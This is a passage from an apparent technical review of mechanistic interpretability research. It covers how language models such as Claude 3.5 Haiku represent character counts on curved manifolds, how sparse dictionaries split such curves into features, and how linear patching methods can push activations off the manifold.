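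The text doesn't give the limit. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The second line doesn't narrow this range. With a limit of 51, "aluminum" would have fitted, so even a perfect counter couldn't be certain of a line break here. Haiku gave one a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

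They also removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A curve through six dimensions

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A probe can score this well if the count rises fairly steadily along some direction. This is true when the count is stored along a single direction, but also when it is stored on a helix, where it rises along the axis.

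Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages to see what shape they form. It took six components to capture 95% of the variance, whereas one would have captured nearly all of it if the count lay on a straight line. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

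A straight line would represent 150 counts poorly. Neighbouring counts have to be further apart than the noise in the activations, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Normalization makes this worse, because it removes differences in length, and points far out along a line have nearly the same direction. The model could instead give each count its own direction, but this would use 150 dimensions for one variable. A curve that stays at about the same distance from the origin avoids both problems, and the more it bends, the more length it has for spacing out the counts.

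### Why the curve ripples

A small example shows what the extra dimensions buy. Give each count an angle $\theta$ and store it as

$$v(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\big).$$

Every such vector has length 1, and the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the angle $\Delta$ between their counts:

$$s(\Delta) = \tfrac15\big(1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos2\Delta\big).$$

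This curve is $\sqrt2$ times as long as a flat circle of radius 1, so neighbouring counts are about 41% further apart. Adding a third wave brings the total to seven dimensions and makes neighbouring counts twice as far apart as on the flat circle.

The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. It reaches 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found it in Haiku's average activations, their probes and the dictionary features for the count.

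They explain it by starting from an ideal pattern of similarities, in which each count resembles its neighbours and is perpendicular to all the others. This pattern is easy to achieve in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five keeps only the slowest waves, much as in the example above, and it rings. The researchers got the same result from a simulation in which they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions the curve looks like the seam of a baseball, which is also roughly the shape of the colour, date and year curves that Modell and colleagues had plotted.

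The rippled curves described as optimal in the title of that part of the paper are optimal only for these simplified models, which treat all counts alike. In Haiku, precision declines as the count grows. Even so, pure waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, so the simplification is a reasonable approximation.

### Ten features for 150 counts

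The researchers began with probes and patching, partly to see whether they could manage without a dictionary of features, and made little progress. They say they didn't know what to look for, since their probes didn't separate the position in the line from the line's width. They also didn't know where to look, because the model stores the width only at the line breaks. Finally, their regression probes were one-dimensional. Curvature was therefore only one of three reasons the first search failed, and a more flexible probe would not have fixed the other two.

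A dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, helped. Ten of its features respond to the character count. At the word "called" in the example, two are active. One responds between about 35 and 55 characters, and the other between about 45 and 65. At most counts two features overlap like this, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features.

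Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The later features also cover wider ranges, as number-sensitive neurons do for larger numbers. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, so the ten features are less likely to be an accident of one training run. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also finds curves for other variables spread over many local features.

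The count isn't perfectly separate from the width, though. The dictionary has three features for counts from about 20 to 45 characters. One is active at any line width, another mainly in wide text, and the third mainly when the line is nearly full.

### Adding up the token lengths

The model starts its count from the embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer. When the researchers averaged the embeddings by token length, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 lay around a circle, with a third component that rose and fell. So the embeddings already contain each token's length, and attention heads can add the lengths up.

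The simplest version needs one attention head. Suppose the head attends to the last line break by default, each token since then receives 5% of its attention, and each token contributes a vector whose length is proportional to its number of characters. At "called", the output is then 0.05 × 42 = 2.1 in some fixed direction. This head would store the count on a straight line, but it would stop working after 20 tokens, which would use up all its attention.

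Haiku splits the counting across several attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues analysed individually. For about the first four tokens after a line break, one head in the first layer attends only to the line break, and its output represents a count between 5 and 20 characters. By about the eighth token, it no longer attends to the line break, and its default estimate becomes 40 characters, the length of eight average tokens. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long. The word "called" comes at about this point in the line, so the default is already close to 42.

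Other heads switch over earlier or later. The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, and the summed outputs lie on a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.97. The analysis leaves out the MLP layers, which affected the count about a quarter as much as attention did.

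### Finding the edge by rotating a curve

The model now has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. To compare two tokens, an attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and an earlier token's activation by another to get a key. The head attends strongly to the earlier token when the dot product of the query and key is large.

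In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, which occurs when the two numbers are equal. The matrices of one head, called a boundary head, raise this maximum to almost 1 and align each count most closely with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This works for any width because the matrices rotate the entire curve at once. Another head, chosen at random from the same layer, showed almost no such pattern.

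The five-dimensional example shows how one matrix can do this. If each character is 2 degrees, a matrix that turns the $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ pair by 10 degrees and the $(\cos2\theta, \sin2\theta)$ pair by 20 degrees moves every count forward by five characters. If the keys store the width in the same way, the match is perfect when five characters are left. With 8 left, as at "called", the similarity is $s(6°) = 0.99$, and with 30 left it is $s(50°) = 0.39$. On a flat circle, the similarity with 30 left would be 0.64, so the extra waves make the head more selective. This wouldn't work on an arbitrary curve, since no single matrix would move all its points along the curve by the same amount.

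A count stored on a straight line wouldn't allow it either, because the dot product would multiply the count by the line width. A count of 42 in a line of 50 gives the same product, 2,100, as a count of 35 in a line of 60, though the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 25. For a fixed width, the product only rises or only falls as the count increases, so it can't peak just before the edge.

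One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters are left in the line. The first one the researchers describe produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Haiku uses about three per layer, each with a different offset, and together they separate all the values near the edge. The sum of their outputs follows a curve as the number of characters left changes, and two principal components capture 92% of its variance. The researchers suggest that this curve needs fewer dimensions because it covers a smaller range, up to about 40 characters.

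### A linear final decision

Finally, the model compares the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. If we simplify each to a single axis, the "aluminum" case is the point (8, 9) and the "tin" case is (8, 4). The model should break the line when the second number is larger. A weighted sum, length minus characters left, is 1 for "aluminum" and −4 for "tin", so a flat boundary separates the two cases.

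Gurnee and colleagues found such a boundary from the average activations. On real text, it predicted whether the next token should be a line break with an AUC of 0.91. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen break scores higher than a randomly chosen non-break, so guessing gives 0.5.) Some of the errors occur because the model can't always predict the next word. The account also doesn't explain how the model handles a next word made of several tokens.

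This is the additive arrangement that suits linear swaps. The same computation therefore includes strongly curved representations in the early layers and a nearly flat one at the end, and a linear method's success could depend on the layer it is applied to.

### Editing the count

The researchers tested the six-dimensional count subspace in two ways. First, they zeroed the activation's component in it at one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size is a weak control, because six random directions contain very little of an activation. The contrast between line breaks and other tokens is better evidence, since general damage would have affected both.

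Second, they changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" example. For each count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ with

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. They did this at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, moving the count at "also" by a matching amount. The word with its full stop needs ten characters, so it should fit if the model takes the count to be 40 or less. Restricting the edit to the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same kind of edit also worked in the two-dimensional subspace for characters left.

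So a large enough linear subspace did capture the variable, as one can for any curve that has a subspace to itself. The argument against a single direction in Haiku is less direct, because it rests on the shape of the averages, the need for resolution and the mechanism of the boundary heads rather than on a failed edit along one direction.

Treating a subspace found by PCA as belonging only to the count also carries some risk, because other features could share its directions. The researchers think this is unlikely here, since the count is active at almost every token and leaves little room for other features.

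### Characters that throw off the count

Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attend to the characters `@@`. In a git diff, a format for recording changes to files, `@@` marks a place where it makes sense to restart the count. If these heads also respond to `@@` in ordinary prose, the mechanism implies that inserting it there should disturb the count.

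When Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the "aluminum" text without changing the line lengths, the counting heads attended partly to the `@@`, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. They then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few, including `>>`, `}}` and `||`, were much more disruptive, and nearly all of these occur in code or as separators. Insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

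The effect also appeared when the model was asked directly which of two lines is shorter. When one line contained `@@`, the answer depended on the length of the text after the `@@`, as it would if the model had restarted its count there. This test doesn't edit activations, so the result can't come from pushing the model into a state that no input produces.

### The curve in open models

Few outside researchers can check results on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the measurements on several families of open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the share of line breaks that each model predicted and the layer where a linear probe read the count best.

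| Model | Breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 (all sizes) | 12–20% | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The last three figures for GPT-2 come from one model. Except for GPT-2, these models have a smooth curve like Haiku's, as does Llama-3.1-8B. In the Llama and Gemma dictionaries the researchers examined, individual features again respond to limited ranges of the count. The curve is simpler than Haiku's, with three components capturing nearly all the variance, compared with six for Haiku. It also appears later, since the best layer was never one of the first two.

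Neither size nor probe scores explain which models can do the task. The largest GPT-2 has several times as many parameters as Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer breaks, which T-Tech attributes to differences in training data. The two Pythia models have almost the same $R^2$, but one predicts nearly twice as many breaks as the other. The smaller Pythia model may represent the count but lack the later steps that use it. The study includes no interventions, so it can't test this.

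In the better models, the curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters, which T-Tech points out is nearly the wrapping width. Unlike the periodic components of the number helix, this curve doesn't seem to keep turning. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fitted an ideal helix to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and it explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150. When they extended the range to 300, this fell to 18%, because the curve did not make a second turn. The period may reflect only the range of counts that the researchers averaged over. An easy check would be to repeat the fit on text wrapped at 80 characters.

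### Whether the helix matters in Llama

Todd and colleagues also found that three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance in the averages at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing these three directions raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5, while removing three random directions had no effect.

A second three-dimensional subspace came from three probes. One predicted the count itself, and the other two predicted its cosine and sine with a period of 155. Ablating this subspace made little difference at line widths up to 150, even though the probes could read the count from it. One likely reason is that training a probe finds the direction that best predicts the count after cancelling out noise, and the activation may change little along that direction as the count changes. Ablating it then leaves most of the count information in place. A null result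 from ablating a subspace chosen by probes is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable.

In their main experiment, they trained a small add-on to the model's weights to move the activations towards an ideal shape, without training on the correct line breaks. Several shapes helped. The table gives the average error over widths up to 300.

| Training target | Directions used | Error in characters |
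|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | Three probe directions | 7.3 |
| The count as a plain number | One probe direction | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle | Two probe directions | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | One probe direction | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix | Three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | Top three principal components | 13.2 |
| Correct line breaks (ordinary training) | | 4.6 |

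The helix did best of the geometric targets, but a single direction achieved about 90% of its improvement, and a helix in three random directions achieved almost half. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the early layers to track the count at all. Shape mattered more in month arithmetic, where the same method reached 73.3% accuracy with circles and 60.5% with evenly spaced lines.

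Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model also hardly helped, reducing the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, whereas copying the whole layer-5 activation gave the full improvement. Todd and colleagues conclude that the training had useful effects outside the directions it targeted. Their result shows that training a model towards a helix can make it count better, but not that the original model reads its count from those three directions, and the ablation suggests that it mostly doesn't.

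### Other positions and lengths

The rotation mechanism also appears in a second model on a different task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer read the target length and became more active as the sentence approached that length, each over a different stretch, much like the boundary heads.

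The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third should end. The model stores the length at the mark that closes each string. When they copied the activations at those marks from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters into one with strings of 30 to 50, the model ended the third string at about the shorter length. Because they copied whole activations, this shows where the length is stored but not the shape of its representation. The evidence for the shape is observational. The heads' keys for different lengths lie on one curve and their queries for different positions on another, the two curves line up where length and position match, and the similarities show the same ringing as in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads' output active near the ends of tweets, DNA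 sequences and table cells in hand-picked examples.

Other ordered quantities fit less well. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. Bassi and Tomar report clean curves for bracket depth and table columns, but no orderly curve for the size of numbers. The bracket result is weaker than it sounds, because more than 90% of the variance lay in one component, which is closer to a straight line than to a curve. In the Gemma model they plotted, depths 2 to 10 also had almost identical directions, while depth 0 stood apart. A direction that only separates "inside brackets" from "outside" could produce that pattern. Their swaps tested only whether a probe could still read the variable, so they don't show what the models use.

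Indentation matches the Haiku result better, at least in Qwen. Qwen's attention heads rearranged the indentation levels much more than Gemma's did, and kept them in order. They rearranged the values for number size just as strongly, but did not keep them in order.

Some length information can also be changed along a single direction. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24 made its answers to school maths problems longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. The probe's estimates on those problems were rough, off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. A direction that separates "more" from "less" is enough for a model that needs only a rough idea of how much it has left to write,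 whereas in the "aluminum" example an error of one character would put the word on the wrong line. But Merzouk and colleagues tested only whether one direction was enough to read and shift the length, which doesn't rule out a curve. Haiku's character count could also be read linearly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, and researchers saw its curve only when they plotted the averages for each value.

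## What sparse dictionaries recover from a curved feature

Ten dictionary features reconstruct Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve almost exactly, but each one looks like a detector for a range of counts. Someone who found only one of them would have no reason to suspect a curve. This problem is general because sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions, and a dictionary can do this for every point on a curve even if no feature, or small group of features, corresponds to the whole curve.

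### Why training adds features to a circle

Suppose a network stores a compass bearing as a point on a circle of radius 1, with north at (0, 1) and east at (1, 0). Four features pointing north, east, south and west can rebuild every bearing exactly. Northeast, for example, is 0.71 times north plus 0.71 times east. But many sparse autoencoders are trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of these coefficients. That sum is 1.41 for northeast and 1 for north. A fifth feature pointing northeast would lower the sum there to 1. Adding features keeps lowering the average penalty, but by less each time. If neighbouring features rebuild each point exactly, the average sum over the circle is 1.27 with four evenly spaced features, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24.

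In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on a circle. The features spread around the circle, and each was active on a shorter arc as their number grew. The loss levelled off only once there were dozens of features.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that with an L1 penalty, an extra direction can lower the loss even when the existing ones already span the feature's subspace. That proof doesn't cover autoencoders that cap the number of active features instead, but a second result shows that if the cap is lower than the feature's dimension, the number of directions needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. On the compass circle with one active feature at a time, keeping the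 error within 10% of the radius takes 32 directions, and keeping it within 5% takes 63.

Dictionary entries used for a common curve are not available for rarer features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented only 3 million features because a single very common curved feature took up so many of the entries. They couldn't tell whether this happens in real networks. When the points also varied in their distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off early and the autoencoders did not tile the shape. The weekday circles in language models vary in radius too, so we can't tell from theory alone what happens to them.

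### Global and local capture

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues defined two ways for a dictionary to represent a manifold. They assume that each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds. A dictionary captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ globally, to precision $\varepsilon$, if one fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ features satisfies

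$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $D_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i(x)$ is its coefficient, and $k$ is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold (2 for a circle, 3 for a helix). The same few features have to reconstruct every point on the manifold.

Local capture, or tiling, uses different features in different places. It comes in two forms:

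- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch, and the sets of features active in different places hardly overlap.
- In dilution, several redundant features are active at every point. The sets overlap heavily from place to place, but no group as small as $k$ accounts for the whole manifold.

Global capture is hard for an ordinary sparse autoencoder because it allows only non-negative coefficients. With that limit, two feature directions can cover only the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three features unless a bias shifts the circle.

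Bhalla and colleagues proved that global capture follows from three conditions. Some $k$ of the dictionary's directions must span the manifold's flat space, the reconstruction error must be small, and every two directions must have an absolute cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle this limit is 1/3. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 1/2, so the third condition rules out a third feature in the circle's plane. The theorem shows that a dictionary without surplus directions captures the circle, but it doesn't establish when training would produce such a dictionary. It also assumes an idealized encoder rather than a trained one.

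### Synthetic shapes and Llama

The researchers first looked for these regimes in artificial data. They placed 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space, and trained autoencoders with 512 features on sums of four shapes at a time. To score how well an autoencoder captured a shape, they picked the few features whose directions best explained it, set the others to zero, and measured how much of the shape's variance remained.

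The score peaked when about four features could be active at once. Lower limits split the shapes across unrelated groups of features, and higher limits diluted them. Even the best limit was a compromise, because four active features cannot cover the about ten dimensions that four of these shapes span on average.

They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features each, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. The test concepts were colours, temperature, age, geography, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. Reconstruction of a concept kept improving as they added features, even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the concept spans. So the usual result was dilution, the mixed case, rather than clean capture or shattering.

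This result is an average over concepts and designs, so some individual cases may have been cleaner. It also covers more than curves, since the researchers describe four of the nine concepts, including temperature and age, as lines, for which a single feature could in principle be enough.

The features were often easy to misread. For calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, which were active at ten-year intervals, and others for the decade. Different autoencoders also learned quite different features for the same concept, but they agreed closely when the researchers compared only the activity along a given manifold. The manifold's shape therefore seems to be more reproducible than the features that cover it.

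### Ablating or amplifying one feature

The compass shows how this affects experiments on single features. Three example dictionaries all reconstruct every bearing exactly. The first has four features and the second has eight, and in both at most two are active at a time. The third has 24 features, spaced 15 degrees apart. Those within 90 degrees of the bearing are active, each with a coefficient of one sixth of the cosine of the angle between the feature and the bearing. Ablating the north feature subtracts its contribution from the activation, and the table shows where the point ends up.

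| Original bearing | 4 features | 8 features | 24 overlapping features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (north) | Centre of the circle | Centre of the circle | 0°, radius 0.83 |
| 20° | 90°, radius 0.34 | 45°, radius 0.48 | 24°, radius 0.85 |
| 60° | 90°, radius 0.87 | Unchanged | 64°, radius 0.96 |
| 180° (south) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

With eight features, the ablation has a drastic but local effect. Three quarters of all bearings don't change, so on a test set that covers the compass evenly, the feature looks like a detector for "north" that matters on a minority of inputs. With 24 overlapping features, the ablation never turns a point by more than about 5 degrees, because the remaining features still carry the bearing. Yet all three columns describe the same example network, which depends completely on the circle.

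*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) reports a local effect of this kind in a transformer trained on recordings of neurons. Ablating a cluster of features tuned to visual patterns at 0 degrees made that orientation much harder to decode and barely affected decoding of the others. The paper interprets this as precise, sparse encoding of features, but the result would be the same if the model represented all orientations on a single circle and each dictionary feature covered part of it.

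In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, ablating one feature also rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers knew it was tied to. They used steering instead, because the effect of adding a large amount of one feature doesn't depend on how many others carry the same information.

Amplification gives larger effects, but it doesn't move points along the circle. Adding 2 units of north takes south exactly to north, but it takes east to a bearing of 27 degrees at radius 2.24 and triples the radius of north without changing its direction. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with single features is often brittle.

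To change the bearing cleanly, we would have to give every feature in the group the coefficient it has at the new bearing. In this example, that is the same as swapping the circle's plane. A DAS search with $k = 2$ could therefore succeed on a variable even when ablating any single feature has little effect, so small effects from single-feature ablations are poor evidence that a network doesn't use a variable.

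### Regrouping features after training

If a dictionary has split a curve across several features, the remedy is to work out which features belong together. The clustering that found the weekday circles compared feature directions. This works when features for neighbouring parts of the curve point in similar directions, as the eight compass features do (neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71). It fails under global capture, where the features that span a plane may be perpendicular.

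Bhalla and colleagues instead used which features are active together. They set $s_i = 1$ when feature $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ when it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive features, and $b_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $w_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ are active together more often than the rest of the dictionary would explain, and negative if they are active together less often. Global capture should give positive couplings, shattering should give negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture. The method therefore groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

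The couplings clearly separated nine features already known to belong to colours, days or temperature into those three groups, but the cosine similarity of the features' directions didn't. The probability that one feature is active given that another is, a much simpler measure, also worked well. The test was small, and the researchers regard regrouping as a workaround, particularly under dilution, where the couplings are least orderly.

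They then ran the method on a Llama dictionary without specifying what to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a previously undescribed manifold that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. That manifold is only one example of unsupervised discovery, and they present the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used autoencoders in which each feature multiplies two weighted sums of the activation, so combinations of features can describe curved surfaces directly. (The equation of a circle, $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, is made of such products.) They grouped features that interact strongly in the autoencoder's weights, extracted a three-dimensional subspace for each group, and only then plotted activations in it. They saw some nonlinear structure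 in about half of the roughly 50 candidates they inspected in Qwen3-0.6B, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. They chose the most interesting examples to show and left causal tests for later work.

### Learning groups from the start

A block-sparse featurizer avoids regrouping by making a small group of directions, called a block, its basic unit. It computes several coefficients for each block, keeps the blocks whose coefficient vectors are longest, and sets the rest to zero. The coefficients can be negative, so one block of two directions can represent every compass heading. The length of the block's coefficient vector shows how strongly the feature is present, and the vector's position within the block shows the feature's value.

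*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions on artificial sums of manifolds. A single block recovered a shape with an average $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an ordinary autoencoder. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) repeated the comparison on 64 lines and 64 curved shapes, and allowed regrouping for the ordinary autoencoder. The table shows the average $R^2$.

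| Method | Shapes occur independently | Some shapes tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping helps, but it can merge two shapes just because they appear in the same inputs, as concepts in real text often do. Jerpelea and Ananthram had also tried regrouping on real vision models, using correlations and Ising-style couplings, "without great success".

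Block-sparse featurizers can also split a shape. When they did in these tests, they nearly always used two blocks, each holding different dimensions of the shape. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, most features were still split, and the researchers had to ablate quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. A weak result from ablating one block therefore needs the same caution as a weak result from ablating a single feature.

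Dalili and Mahdavi applied a similar method to months in the language model Mistral 7B. They selected 77 ordinary features but only eight groups that respond to month names. The monthly averages within the dominant group formed a complete ring in calendar order, which shows that grouping can reassemble a known circle.

The better evidence for finding unknown features comes from vision models. Earlier researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different angles in the image classifier InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues found one block that covers all the angles as a single loop. Its first three waves, which repeat once, twice and three times per turn, account for 89% of its variance. In the vision model DINOv3, they also found blocks for lighting and shadows that nobody had specified. When they moved the sun in rendered scenes, the lighting block's length followed the brightness of the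 scene.

Labels can help keep a concept in one group. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used outlines of labelled objects to train groups on DINOv3. For object categories whose labels they withheld, one group detected 66% of the image crops that contained the object, compared with 59% for a block-sparse featurizer that was trained with labels in a simpler way. The gain is modest, and a group's response to objects gives little evidence about whether it contains a curve.

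Blocks are still flat subspaces, so they suit curves that don't share a subspace with other features. They would fail to separate the layers of an onion representation, because all the layers lie in the same directions. A block could contain the whole representation and reconstruct it perfectly, but the separate items would be as hard to find as before.

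## Measuring how linear patches push activations off the manifold

Swapping a single coordinate on the weekday circle put the activation near the centre of the circle. That point is off-manifold, meaning that ordinary inputs don't produce activations there. The later layers were trained only on activations that ordinary inputs produce, so their response to an off-manifold point may not reflect how the network normally works. Patching a linearly stored variable can also push activations off the manifold, and Grant and colleagues showed that this is hard to avoid.

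### Why swaps leave the region

Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius $r$, and the source $(r, 0)$ and base $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. About 9% of random swaps end up outside the disc if the activations fill it evenly, but nearly all swaps leave the edge if the activations lie only there.

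Grant and colleagues proved more generally that swapping any coordinates between two points in a region always produces points in that region only if each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Some regions with gaps also meet it, such as the four corner points of a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In DAS, the relevant axes are the ones it has learned.

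By the same argument, a researcher who swaps just one subspace needs only a weaker condition. Everything that occurs inside the subspace must be able to occur with everything outside it. The weekday circle meets this condition when $k = 2$, provided that any day can occur with anything else the network stores. Two correlated variables can violate this condition even if both are perfectly linear. For example, if plural subjects appeared only in long sentences, swapping the subject's number alone would create a combination that the network never produces.

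### Three methods in language models

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations. For mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions, they repeated an earlier experiment on how Llama-3-8B-Instruct tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, with 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer. For sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions. For Boundless DAS, they used 1,000 patched activations from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model used in the original study.

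Grant and colleagues' main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match another set. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of natural activations, one of which had the values that the patches were meant to produce. The distances for all three methods exceeded the baseline, although for mean-difference patching this was an average over all layers. The distances for different methods aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and layers. They also stress that the result shows only that divergence occurs, not that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

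### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't change what the later layers compute. The simplest case is a change $v$ that the next weight matrix $W$ maps to zero, since $W(h + v) = Wh$. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only part of the information in a coordinate. Suppose they use only its sign, and its value is usually 3 in long sentences and 1 in short ones. Copying the 1 into the activation for a long sentence creates an unnatural combination, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same.

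Pernicious divergence changes the output through a mechanism that ordinary inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues built a small network to demonstrate this. Its activations have four numbers. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
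u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. The first class-A activation gives $u_1 = 0.25$, and the second gives $u_2 = 0.5$. Both class-B activations give zero on every unit. The third unit is zero for all four activations.

The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero, but $u_3$ rises to 0.5, which flips the answer to "A". A researcher who looks only at the output would count the patch as a success, even though it worked through a unit that no natural input activates.

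The damage may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a context input and a third class, C. When the context input is 0.9, no natural activation leads to the answer "C", but the patched activation does. At 0.5, the patch still gives "A". Since it is impossible to test every context, they recommend testing patches in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

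### Training a patch to stay close

For every swap, the hypothesis specifies which values the patched activation should represent. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss uses this to give DAS a natural target. The researcher collects ordinary activations that have those values and averages them to get $h_{CL}$. Training then moves the patched activation $\hat h$ towards the average by minimizing

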